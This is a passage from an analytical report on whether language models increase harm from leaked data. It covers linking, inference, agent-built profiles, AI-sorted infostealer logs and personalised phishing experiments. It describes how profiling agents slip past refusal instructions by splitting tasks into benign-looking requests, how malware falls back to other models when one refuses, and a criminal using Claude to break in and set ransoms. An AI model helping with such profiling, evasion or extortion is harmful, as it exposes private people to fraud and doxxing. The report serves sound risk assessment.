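A sample of 5,000 queries is too small to measure a rate that low, since a single false claim would put F at one in 5,000. The researchers must have used a threshold at which they saw no false claims. The true rate could still be as high as about three in 5,000, which would make precision 1.5% instead of 90%. Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates vary a great deal when matches are rare. Their result makes it plausible that a cautious attacker can pick out a few people from a very large crowd, but it gives little idea of how often such an attacker would be wrong.

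### Working out what no record states

Besides linking records, a model can attempt attribute inference, which means working out facts about a person that the text doesn't state. Modern work on this starts with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). In one of the paper's examples, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". The writer names no place, but hook turns are particularly associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 inferred that city.

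Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight facts about each writer. GPT-4, the best of them, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy varied with the fact in question:

| Attribute | Accuracy of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
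| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers counted a model's answer as right if it matched their own labels, which they based on reading the comments, not on asking the Reddit users. The researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the harder cases, while the models could do neither. The test therefore shows that a model can reproduce most of what a careful reader would conclude, but it can't show that a model can infer things a reader would miss. If both mistook a frugal person for a poor one, the model's answer would count as correct. The researchers also placed nearly three-quarters of their labels in the two easiest of five difficulty grades.

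The model clearly reduces the time and money needed. Human labelling took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, and Staab and colleagues estimate that a model does the work 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply. This matters little to a fraudster who has already chosen Joan, but 13 minutes per profile is prohibitive for one who has a shop's records on two million customers and wants to know which of them are elderly and live alone.

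Later researchers have mostly refined the data and the scoring. Lermen and colleagues describe AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues that uses four agents together to profile accounts, with a reported accuracy of 85–92%. Staab and colleagues kept their profiles private because the profiles described real people. *SPARC* (2026) reports that other researchers then built substitutes, including more than 7,800 comments by invented characters. *SPARC* itself studies transcribed speech instead of written posts, so it would be relevant to leaked recordings of customer calls.

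*GraphProfiler* (2026) requires the model to answer "Unknown" when the texts don't support a conclusion and forbids guessing from stereotypes. Staab and colleagues had asked for three guesses every time. The stricter rules are more useful for estimating harm, because a profile with a guess in every field looks much more complete than it is.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish inference from what they call attribute aggregation, in which a model finds exact facts already published in scattered places. In their example, a research agent found the name of a person's cat in a hidden comment in a web page's code, so it didn't need to infer anything. Some websites ask for a pet's name before resetting a password, so even a fact this trivial might help someone take over an account. They also reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade, and by their count less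 than 8% were about inference, aggregation or leaks through agents.

### Building a whole profile

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, combined searching, linking and inference in a single agent. They sort the results into three tiers according to how much work each takes:

- **Direct information** is what an ordinary search finds, such as an email address or a link to a personal page.
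- **Contextually inferred information** follows from a single source that doesn't state it, as Melbourne follows from the hook turn.
- **Aggregated mosaic information** appears only when somebody combines several sources.

In one example of the last tier, the agent found posts tagged with cafés near a volunteer's workplace in one city, weekend posts from another city, and reviews of expensive restaurants in both. From these it inferred the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had revealed any of it.

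The agent starts with only a full name and an employer or university. It searches, discards results that look irrelevant, reads the rest, and adds, updates or deletes facts in a file. It then looks for gaps and searches again, up to five times. Chen and colleagues ran it on 30 computer scientists who had consented, and asked three doctoral students to do the same job by hand.

| | Facts per person | Facts correct | Photos correct | Time |
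|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 83% | 21 min |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 77% | 5 min |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 77% | 14 min |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 40% | 18 min |

The paper's headline figures of more than 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3 come from different models in this test. Gemini cost under $3 but took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was the accurate model that finished in under 10 minutes, but it refused 30% of the requests. A cheap, quick and accurate profile is probably still achievable, especially since these models are now well behind the best.

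Two people checked the accuracy of every fact and web address by hand, including about 8,000 facts for one tool. Both labelled about 30% of the sample, and they agreed on more than 95% of it. Most of their disagreements were over how finely to divide a fact. This also affects the comparison with the students, because one person may count "worked at three universities" as one fact and another may count it as three. Chen and colleagues then repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked their own profiles. This is better evidence than the first check because people know their own lives. The volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts, 70% of the web addresses and 60% of the photographs, and the agent took six minutes per person.

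The students are a weak baseline because they were not professional investigators. The study also doesn't compare the agent with a conventional tool that gathers public profiles automatically. It does compare the agent with GPT-4o using ordinary web search and reasoning, which found nine facts per person in about the time the agent took to find 70. Much of the gain therefore came from the program that kept sending the model back to search, and an evaluator who tested only a chatbot would have missed that gain.

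The facts were also mostly of less worrying kinds, and a large share were accomplishments and online profiles. In a separate survey, 60 people rated health and money as the most sensitive subjects, at 7 out of 7, and the agent found almost nothing about either. It did better on locations, which they rated at 6.9. On average across models, about 87% of the location facts were correct.

Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. The first was to instruct the models not to help profile private individuals. This blocked 6.9% of GPT-4o's requests at the reasoning stage, but nothing at the other three stages of the agent's work and nothing for the other models. The second was to plant text in web pages to distract the model or feed it false facts, which worked at most 0.23% of the time. They also recommend that publishers remove hidden data from photographs and stop linking people's profiles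 automatically, but didn't test how much that would help.

The instructions probably failed because the agent never requests a profile. It sends requests to judge whether a search result is relevant or to report what a page mentions, and each one looks like office work. Gemini's research tool refused every time when given the whole task at once, whereas the agent using a Gemini model was refused in only 3% of cases. In experiments by Ko and colleagues, where the task of linking two tables was visible to the model, a similar instruction cut Claude 4.5's rate of successful linking from 98% to 3% when the user named a target.

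### Errors in machine-built profiles

At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven errors, and nothing in the profile marks them. Accuracy also varied by type of fact. Averaged across the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent was right about accomplishments 97% of the time, but about personality, values and beliefs only 52% of the time.

Some errors come from merging people with similar names. Four in ten of the photographs in the volunteers' profiles failed the check, even though the facts beside them were mostly right. An agent that builds on its own findings could make such a mistake worse. For example, if it confuses the Joan Tranter it is researching with another who runs a riding school, it will start searching for pages about horses and treating pages about the wrong woman as relevant. Chen and colleagues did not measure this effect, but Martens and colleagues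 saw whole clusters of records merge in the same way with a conventional method. Ko and colleagues exclude near-identical people from their benchmark and leave these cases for later work.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence on wrong identifications. Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, removed the direct identifiers, and asked models in 15 configurations to name each person. The five best configurations were right 47–48% of the time. Sometimes the model chose somebody else even though the correct name appeared in the search results, and in 82% of those cases it named a specific, uninvolved person.

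A model's stated confidence helps to filter out such errors, but only if the attacker knows which confidence levels to trust. For six configurations, keeping only the answers with high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, 97% of the answers it rated "very high" were correct, but only 44% of those it rated "high". A threshold that works for one model can therefore be useless for another, and an attacker with no list of correct answers can't easily check whether it works.

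Wen and Li also replaced true details in the interviews with false ones, which cut average accuracy from 75% to 34% on a sample of 143 interviews. Several models flagged the contradictions between the new details and their candidate, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the candidate. This was the right decision because the researchers had planted the contradictions, but it would be wrong if the candidate were a namesake, since a contradiction is often the only sign that two records belong to different people.

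A model can also rely on facts that are out of date or were true only briefly. Chen and colleagues' agent replaces an old fact when it finds a newer one. This works for dated web pages but not for password lists, which have no dates. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), which concerns AI assistants that remember their users, considers several reasons why people might reject a model's conclusions about them. The model may have mistaken a passing task for a lasting trait, or built a strong claim from several weak clues. If Joan once ordered a cot for her niece, a model might wrongly infer that Joan has a baby.

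### From public text to leaked records

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text that people or institutions had made public. Leaked records differ from that text in several ways, some of which make a model less useful.

Most importantly, leaked records often carry exact keys. An ordinary query can join Joan's shop and forum records by email address, with less risk of confusing her with another Joan. Lermen and colleagues had to delete links and account names to make their task difficult, and the classical method's recall of 0.1% depends on that deletion. When records share an email address, a phone number or a rare password, the situation is closer to Ko and colleagues' test with eight films, in which the old method and the new one performed almost equally well. Martens and colleagues' results on imitation leaks also suggest that conventional tools do well in such cases.

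Leaked rows can also be so short that a model learns very little from them. An entry such as "J. Tranter, Accounts" contains far less information than ten years of forum posts. In the Reddit film test, recall was 1.2% at 99% precision for people with only one film in common, and a staff list provides about as little information.

The people in these studies were also unusually visible, because they had linked to their careers, published papers or invited questions from strangers. Wen and Li found that some models could name 15–28% of subjects from training alone, without web search. With search, models identified the person in 91% of cases where the right name appeared in a result, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53% of subjects. Neither method would identify Joan, who has almost no public profile.

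A leak can supply the list of candidates that a search engine could not. It can also contain what Chen and colleagues' agent failed to find on the public web, such as salaries, sick notes and bank details. People also write more freely when they don't expect strangers to read their words. Staab and colleagues say their method would work just as well on illegally obtained chat logs, but they did not test this.

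The nearest thing to such a trial used search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They resemble the browser histories in infostealer logs. Ko and colleagues excluded histories in which people had searched for themselves, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. In ten cases, a web-connected agent named a person and the researchers could support the identification with public evidence. They had picked promising histories out of 1.6 million, so the ten-in-40 rate should not be applied to leaks in general. But no email address or password linked the histories to anyone, so a breach search service would not have identified these people.

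A model might therefore add the most where a leak contains plenty of prose and few keys, as in the files from Joan's employer. Those files may include an out-of-office reply that gives her mobile number, which the shop also has. A simple script could find the number, and a database could then match the two records. The script would miss a message in which a colleague calls her Joan and offers her a lift home to the town in the shop's record. That message would make it much more likely that the J. Tranter in accounts is the shop's customer, but a person or a model would have to read it.

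## How criminals use models to sort stolen data

A criminal who holds 10,000 infostealer logs, or a copy of a company's file server, first has to decide what to look at. The experiments on linking and inference did not include this step, because they started with a person to identify or a dataset to search. Sorting means ranking victims or files by how much money they are likely to bring in. The ranking may determine whether anyone opens the file that mentions Joan Tranter, though it reveals nothing new about her.

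### The cost of reading

People who follow the trade say that criminals steal far more than they use. A podcast episode, Talos Takes' *The VOLTA infostealer*, describes theft as the easy part and finding the victims who are worth the effort as slow and tedious. UT Austin's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you*, from a university security office, looks at it from the victim's side. A stolen laptop's log used to land in a pile of tens of thousands that mostly went unread, so its owner was safe through obscurity. These are impressions rather than measurements, but simple economics supports them. A log is worth reading only if

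p × v > c,

where p is the chance that the log is valuable, v is what a valuable log brings in, and c is the cost of reading one.

Suppose one log in 500 is worth $500 and the rest are worth nothing, so the average log is worth $1. If a person paid $12 an hour takes ten minutes to read a log, each one costs $2 to read, and reading them all would lose money. A cheap filter can make the work profitable because the person then reads only the logs it selects. The table compares two filters on 10,000 logs, 20 of them valuable. All the figures are invented, including the model's price of two cents per log.

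| Method | Logs a person reads | Valuable logs found | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 20 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Keyword search | 500 | 12 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Language model | 100 | 16 | $400 | $7,600 |

Sorting the stolen data with a model adds 16 victims compared with leaving it unread, but only four compared with keyword search. If the criminal has time to attack only 12 people, the model adds none over keyword search, although the 12 it finds might be richer.

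Keyword search is a realistic alternative to using a language model because criminals already sell it. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* reports that Flare analysed 470 forum posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Sellers offered to search their stolen logs for passwords from a particular company, place or type of account.

Documents are harder to search. Gal (2025), in *AI’s Role in Turning Massive Data Leaks into Hacker Paydays*, describes a leak from the telecoms company Orange. Its main folder held 8,601 files in many formats, and Gal says most hackers look at only a small part of a leak like this. Gal's company, Hudson Rock, gave an AI model the list of file names, and the model picked out the promising ones, including a file with sensitive details of hundreds of thousands of customers. But a keyword search would also have found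 that file, which had "sso" (the usual abbreviation for single sign-on) in its name, and another with "MASTERCARD" in its name. Gal doesn't compare the model with keyword search. The article ends by inviting readers to book a call with Hudson Rock, which sells protection against infostealers.

Reading 8,601 files by hand is also more feasible than Gal suggests. At a minute each, it would take 143 hours, or under four weeks of full-time work, which is worthwhile if a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars depends on it. Models should therefore make the most difference where each item is worth very little, as with infostealer logs, or where a dump is too large for a small gang to read.

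### Malware that ranks its victims

The clearest example of sorting by a language model is VOLTA-AUTODOXER, a Windows infostealer. Fetterman (2026), in *Appraisal by AI*, published the analysis on 31 October for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company. Markovic (2026), in *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data*, describes how the malware works:

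1. It copies passwords, payment cards, login sessions and other files from the computer. From these it assembles a profile that includes the victim's home address, employer and probable year of birth.
2. It uses the stolen sessions to collect more, for example by searching the victim's Gmail for receipts that confirm the home address.
3. It sends the profile to a commercial language model, which has to rank the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money. The model also has to assess the victim's password habits and look for connections between scattered details, such as a university and a password.

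Only the last stage involves a model. Yet *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) quotes Fetterman as saying that the previous stage, the search through the victim's live accounts, is what really sets VOLTA apart. That search is further theft rather than analysis of data that has already leaked, so it doesn't count towards aggregation uplift. A script could also do some of the model's work, such as checking whether a password contains the name of the victim's street, but it can't easily notice a connection that its author didn't think of.

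The criminal receives both the assembled profile and the model's analysis of it, so comparing the two would show what the model added. If the model refuses, VOLTA tries two others, and Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* notes that the malware can skip the analysis entirely. Dutta (2026) reports in *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions* that Talos regards VOLTA as a mature infostealer with an optional AI layer added at the end, and did not track whether anyone had used it on real victims. The program has blank slots for each customer's settings, which suggests that its author offers customised copies for sale, but not that anyone has bought one.

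The evidence on Dolphin X is weaker. *Dolphin X Stealer Targets 300+ Apps and Profiles Users with AI* (2026), by the security company Varonis, reports that a seller was advertising this malware on a crime forum in July. One of the malware's 329 listed features is an "AI Profiler", which scores the owner of each infected computer by the programs they use, the websites they visit and the software they have installed. The criminal gets a daily summary that lists the most promising victims first. Varonis obtained the control panel that customers use and recorded its network traffic, but did not run the malware on an infected machine. Its account of the profiler therefore relies on the panel and the seller's description. Neither shows how well the scores pick out valuable victims, or whether a language model produces them.

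The developer of an earlier infostealer, Xillen Stealer, made a similar promise but did not keep it. Gould (2025), in *Xillen Stealer Updates to Version 5 to Evade AI Detection*, examined the code of a component named "AITargetDetection" and found placeholders for training a machine-learning model, but no model. The component scored victims by matching keywords and other fixed indicators, such as cryptocurrency wallets, business email addresses and wealthy countries. The developer had also listed words that suggest wealth, such as "CEO" and "investor", but the program didn't use the list. The label "AI" on criminal software is therefore weak evidence that it uses a model. The fair comparison for VOLTA and Dolphin X is a conventional sorter inside an infostealer, like Xillen's.

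### Profiles for sale

A criminal can also leave the sorting to the seller. Markovic (2026) reports in *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* that Hudson Rock found a shop that attaches a short description to each infostealer log. The description covers who seems to own the computer, where that person works and which accounts are worth buying. Buyers can search these descriptions in ordinary language, such as by asking for a way into a healthcare provider's network. They can also filter by country, postcode, date and price.

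One listing offered a computer at an eye clinic in Canada for $10. The log held 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies, and according to the description, the machine was probably used at the front desk. If malware had infected Joan's computer at work, a similar description might mention that its owner handles invoices for a building-supplies firm. The accounting websites in her browser history would be enough to infer this, even if nothing in the log stated it. A buyer who searched for her employer's web address could find the log without the description, but a buyer looking for anyone who pays invoices at a medium-sized firm could not easily find it with keywords.

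Older shops offered part of this. Genesis Market, which authorities took down in 2023, let buyers search by location and type of account. The new element is a description of what each machine is used for. Gal told Markovic that these descriptions help novices recognise valuable material and save experienced buyers time, although buyers still have to check them. Nobody has published an error rate for the descriptions. Mistakes seem likely when several people share a computer, because the log mixes their data.

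Hudson Rock found several of the advertised logs in its own database, some of them from computers infected within the previous 24 hours, so the shop was offering real and fresh data. Hudson Rock did not verify the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of logs or confirm that anyone had bought one.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an announcement for a similar service that handles large leaks instead of single logs. It supposedly uses machine learning to remove useless system files and organise the rest, so that buyers can pay for the part they want. The person who announced it had more than four years of well-received posts on the forum. That history makes an outright scam less likely, since criminals value their reputations, but it gives little indication of how well the sorting works.

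### TITAN's 700 gigabytes

Extortion gangs already know who the victim is, and they sort stolen data to find the files that the victim would pay most to keep private. The boldest claim comes from a gang called TITAN, which says that its system sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, finds the most embarrassing ones, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly afford. The system supposedly runs on the gang's own computers and processes up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour. Самусенко (2026), in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"), relays these claims in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, from researchers at the security company Positive Technologies.

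Language models read text in tokens, which are fragments of about four characters. If all 700 gigabytes were plain text, they would contain about 175 billion tokens, and a model would have to read 49 million tokens a second to finish in an hour. A gang is unlikely to own enough hardware for that. If the files were about as large as those in the Orange leak, there would be roughly 840,000 of them, and reading only the first 500 tokens of each would require about 116,000 tokens a second. A few powerful servers running a small model could probably manage that. TITAN's figure is therefore believable if the system skims or if ordinary software discards most of the files first, but hard to believe if "processing" means reading everything. A system that skims would miss an important sentence on page 30 of a contract.

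TITAN has a reason to exaggerate, since a victim who believes the gang has found every damaging document may pay more. The same article includes better evidence of intent, from another gang called The Gentlemen. Its members discussed building their own models to search stolen data for valuable files, in chats that became public after a leak at a company that rented them servers. They had no customers or victims to impress in those chats, but they were discussing a plan, not reporting results. Positive Technologies also has a commercial interest, since its analyst recommends two of the company's products in the same statement that warns of the danger.

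### What Anthropic observed

Anthropic can see what criminals ask its Claude models to do, so its reports are closer to direct observation than a seller's advertisement is. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes somebody who demonstrated on a Russian-speaking hacking forum how Claude could analyse infostealer logs. Claude sorted the websites in each log into categories, such as social media and games, counted the visits and built a profile of the victim's interests. Anthropic says this allowed more sophisticated targeting, but it describes no attack that relied on one of the profiles. A script can also count visits, and Hunt profiled a subscriber from website names without a model.

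The same report describes a case with real victims, in which a criminal used Claude to break into organisations and steal their data, potentially affecting at least 17 of them in a month. Claude then analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much ransom to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic doesn't report any payments. Claude also drew up plans comparing ways to make money from each victim, such as extorting the organisation, selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in it. This is the best evidence that a criminal has used a model to sort stolen data during an actual crime. However, it doesn't show how much the sorting contributed, because Claude also helped with the break-ins and wrote the ransom notes.

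Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. In one case, Russian spies used Claude to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic concludes that several of the attackers it followed processed more data than one person could by hand. That is probably true, but Anthropic doesn't estimate what one person could have done with search software, which is the relevant comparison.

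Two other cases in the 2026 report involve combining leaked data. A French-speaking activist built a search engine that cross-referenced breached databases with data from the activist's own break-ins. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers, and let anyone search by name for people connected with a particular political movement. Another French speaker, who ran a shop for stolen payment cards, pooled several French breaches into a searchable service. One of the breaches contained about 400,000 records from a telecoms company, with bank details.

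In the activist's case, Claude helped write the software, and the finished search engine looks much like WeLeakInfo, which needed no language model. The novelty is that one person could build such a service for their own purpose. Whether this is aggregation uplift depends on whether the activist could have built the service without Claude or rented one as good. An evaluator who tested only how well models read stolen records would miss this use of a model.

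Anthropic warns that it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical. It also found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. It argues more broadly that automation cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so more targets become worth attacking. In the inequality p × v > c, this means a smaller c, which implies that people like Joan will lose some of the protection that obscurity gave them.

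### Evidence that would show uplift

The cases show that criminals want models to sort stolen data and that models can do it. They don't include a count of the victims or losses that sorting caused, or a comparison of models with keyword search. It should be possible to collect some of this missing evidence.

Prices are the most accessible evidence. If AI-written profiles help buyers, a log with a profile should sell for more than the same log without one. The $10 listing for the eye clinic doesn't show this, because access to a clinic might sell for $10 even without a profile. Researchers would need to compare prices with and without a profile, either for the same log in two shops or for logs of the same age, country and contents. Logs without profiles are plentiful. Rapid7 counted more than 180,000 for sale at one criminal market in the first half of 2025. Researchers would also need the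 prices that buyers paid, not those that sellers asked.

Even a clear difference in price might not reflect greater harm. A premium of $2 might reflect only the ten minutes of reading the buyer saves. If sellers wrote profiles only for their best logs, the remaining logs would become cheaper, and the price gap would widen without any additional harm.

VOLTA's AI step is optional, and criminals who found the model's analysis useless would have little reason to pay for it. The share of customers who leave it switched on would therefore show how useful they think it is. They could still be wrong, or they could like the convenience without doing any more harm.

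The time from leak to misuse is a closer measure of actual harm. If reading the data is what slows criminals down, models should shorten that time. Fraud that depends on a fact buried in a document, such as who approves payments when a manager is away, is a better test than stolen passwords, which criminals can try automatically without reading anything. Investigators would have to establish when the document leaked and when somebody first used the fact, then compare cases from before and after criminals had capable models.

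Even then, attacks on small firms could rise because break-ins have become easier, with no change in how criminals read what they steal. Studying old leaks avoids part of this problem. Suppose a dump of company documents has circulated since 2020 and hardly anyone has misused it. If criminals now start to contact people named in it and mention details from deep inside the files, easier break-ins can't be the reason. Criminals might be writing better messages, but that would also increase fraud based on old customer tables, which they could always search. A rise in misuse of the documents alone would suggest that criminals can now read them more easily.

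## Whether more personal detail makes attacks succeed more often

Linking, inference and sorting give criminals more facts about more people. Those facts add to the harm only if they make victims more likely to click, pay or talk. Researchers have mostly tested this with spear phishing emails built from public information or details that volunteers supplied. Their experiments suggest that some personal detail makes these emails more effective, but that adding more does not always help.

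### The largest field test

In August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which describes an experiment on 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Web searches for the staff's email addresses turned up public information about 4,010 of them. For most of these 4,010, small language models read the first five search results, wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender from a list and composed a message, for about $0.03 per message. The messages typically offered a conference, a seminar or a research collaboration.

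A senior researcher wrote personalised messages to another 100 people, using the same kind of search results. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. The remaining staff received one of two generic messages, either a password-reset notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by a model.

| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
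|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that personalisation with a language model "almost triples" the click rate. Their exact multiple is 2.74, which matches the rate for all personalised messages, including those the researcher wrote, divided by the rate for all generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, where some of the team work, gives the multiple as "three times" in its heading and 2.4 times in its text. Dividing 10.0% by 4.1% gives the lower figure.

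The published rates also use different denominators. The 10.0% rate for model-personalised messages is a share of messages sent, while the other three rates are shares of messages delivered. As a share of messages delivered, the model-personalised rate is 10.4%, so the published figure slightly understates the effect.

### Comparing people with public information

A more serious problem is that only people with public information could get a personalised message, whereas most generic messages went to people about whom the search had found nothing. Many of those people may not have been reading their email. Between 12% and 21% of the generic messages sent to them bounced, compared with 4% of the model-personalised messages, which suggests that more of their accounts were inactive.

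Fortunately, Czybik and colleagues also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Half received the password notice and half the survey invitation. Comparing only people with public information, and counting only delivered messages, gives a smaller effect:

| Message to people with public information | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate | Advantage of model personalisation |
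|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | – |
| Generic, written by a model | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 1.5 times |
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 2.1 times |
| Both generic messages together | 547 | 32 | 5.9% | 1.8 times |

Personalisation therefore came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it. This estimate is rough, because the control groups produced only 32 clicks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of click rates runs from about 1.2 to 2.5 when the control groups are combined. Against the model-written message alone, it runs from just under 1 to 2.4, which doesn't rule out that personalisation made no difference.

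The messages also differed in more than personal detail. The password notice closely followed a template from the university's own phishing training, and some staff may have recognised it. Two earlier training messages, sent to different parts of the staff in 2024, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so a different generic message might have given a noticeably different multiple.

A week before the first phishing message, the university told all staff to expect an exercise and to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues reasonably conclude that click rates would be higher without such a warning. But the ratio of the personalised click rate to the generic one could be higher or lower. If training mainly teaches people to spot generic messages, a warning would reduce clicks on those more than on personalised ones, and the measured advantage of personalisation would be too large.

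The university also configured its spam filter to let the researchers' messages through. This probably mattered less, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages when the researchers tested it on their attacks. A criminal sending from a server with a bad reputation might have more trouble getting past the filter.

### Why the longest profiles did worst

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups of about equal size, according to the length of the profile that the model had written. If more detail made messages more convincing, people with long profiles should have clicked most. They clicked about half as often as the others:

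| Profile length | Model-personalised messages | Both generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Among people with long profiles, personalised messages did only slightly better than generic ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. These people clicked on generic messages about as often as everyone else, so they were not noticeably warier of phishing in general, though the numbers are small.

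The researchers attribute this to the model using rich information badly. When it had only two or three facts about someone, it repeated them, and the message stayed specific. When it had many, it paraphrased, left out important details and went off topic. To support this, they counted how many words the messages shared with the profiles. Among the long profiles, 70% had almost no overlap between their most frequent words and those of the message, compared with 62% of medium profiles and 65% of short ones.

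These differences seem too small to explain a halving of the click rate. They also measured the share of a profile's words that reappeared in the message, which was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. Long profiles contain more words, so the messages based on them probably reused more words in total and, by that count, included at least as much personal material.

The result might also reflect who was in each group. Someone with a long profile at a university is likely to be an established academic, who may receive unsolicited conference invitations every week and ignore them. That habit wouldn't affect how they respond to a password notice or a staff survey. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned people to long or short profiles at random. To separate them, researchers would have to give the model all the available facts about some established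 academics and only two or three about others.

The senior researcher's messages are better evidence that how the facts are used matters. They drew clicks at more than twice the rate of the model's messages, with the same kind of information. Only 99 arrived, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the model's 10.4%. Something other than the available facts therefore limited the model. Its components were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and today's best models are far more capable, so the gap may well have narrowed.

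### Smaller tests with real clicks

An earlier experiment appears to show a much larger effect. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, telling them to expect targeted marketing emails. They divided the volunteers at random into four groups:

| Message | Click rate |
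|---|---|
| Existing spam, lightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by a model | 54% |
| Researched and written by a model, with human corrections | 56% |

The model searched the web for each volunteer's projects, interests and colleagues, and usually found the right person. The human experts did much less research and sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. It worked as well as the tailored messages, probably because it suited an audience of students and researchers.

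Recipients noticed the extra detail, but the click rates were the same. When the researchers asked what had made the messages seem trustworthy, about 40% of the answers from people who received the model's messages mentioned personalisation, compared with about 20% for the experts' message. Each group had about 25 people, so a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 71%, and the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit from the extra detail. The measured rates may also be too low, because only 60 of the 101 volunteers either claimed their gift card within a week or clicked, and some of the others may never have opened the message.

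*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same rates. They may also have made their way into claims about real crime. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model-written phishing, cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54% in AI-enabled phishing operations and roughly 12% in traditional campaigns. Those figures exactly match the ones from this small test. If the industry report took them from there, they describe volunteers who were expecting marketing emails, and the 12% comes from a single spam email.

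In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from Milan, Maroni (2026) used a system that started with only an email address and tried to work out the owner's name and interests. Eight of the 28 students who received its personalised messages clicked, compared with one of the 27 people who received a generic message. However, Maroni recruited the second group differently and messaged them about three weeks later.

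The differences within the personalised group are more informative:

| Personalised message | People | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 23 | 8 |
| Wrong name | 5 | 0 |
| Topic relevant to the person | 14 | 7 |
| Irrelevant or generic topic | 14 | 1 |

The result for names could easily be chance. If a wrong name made no difference, there would be about a 16% probability that none of the five would click. The result for topics is stronger, although Maroni judged relevance afterwards, and the system may have found relevant topics mainly for people who are active online. Two recipients also replied to correct mistakes, one about a name and the other about an interest, though they may not have recognised the message as a fraud.

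*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht, describes a test at a professional services firm that recorded whether people clicked and whether they completed the requested action. Personalised messages did better on both measures than generic ones from the past. But messages tailored to the organisation led to more completed actions than messages tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests very personal messages may sometimes arouse suspicion. A notice that sounds like it came from Joan Tranter's employer might therefore work better on her than one that mentions her garden.

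### What people say they would do

Researchers can vary the amount of detail more precisely in surveys because they don't have to deceive the participants. But surveys record only what participants say about a message they know is fake.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had a model write eight phishing messages for each. The messages used four levels of detail, each adding to the one before. Participants rated how convincing each message was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

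| Information given to the model | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus a colleague's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

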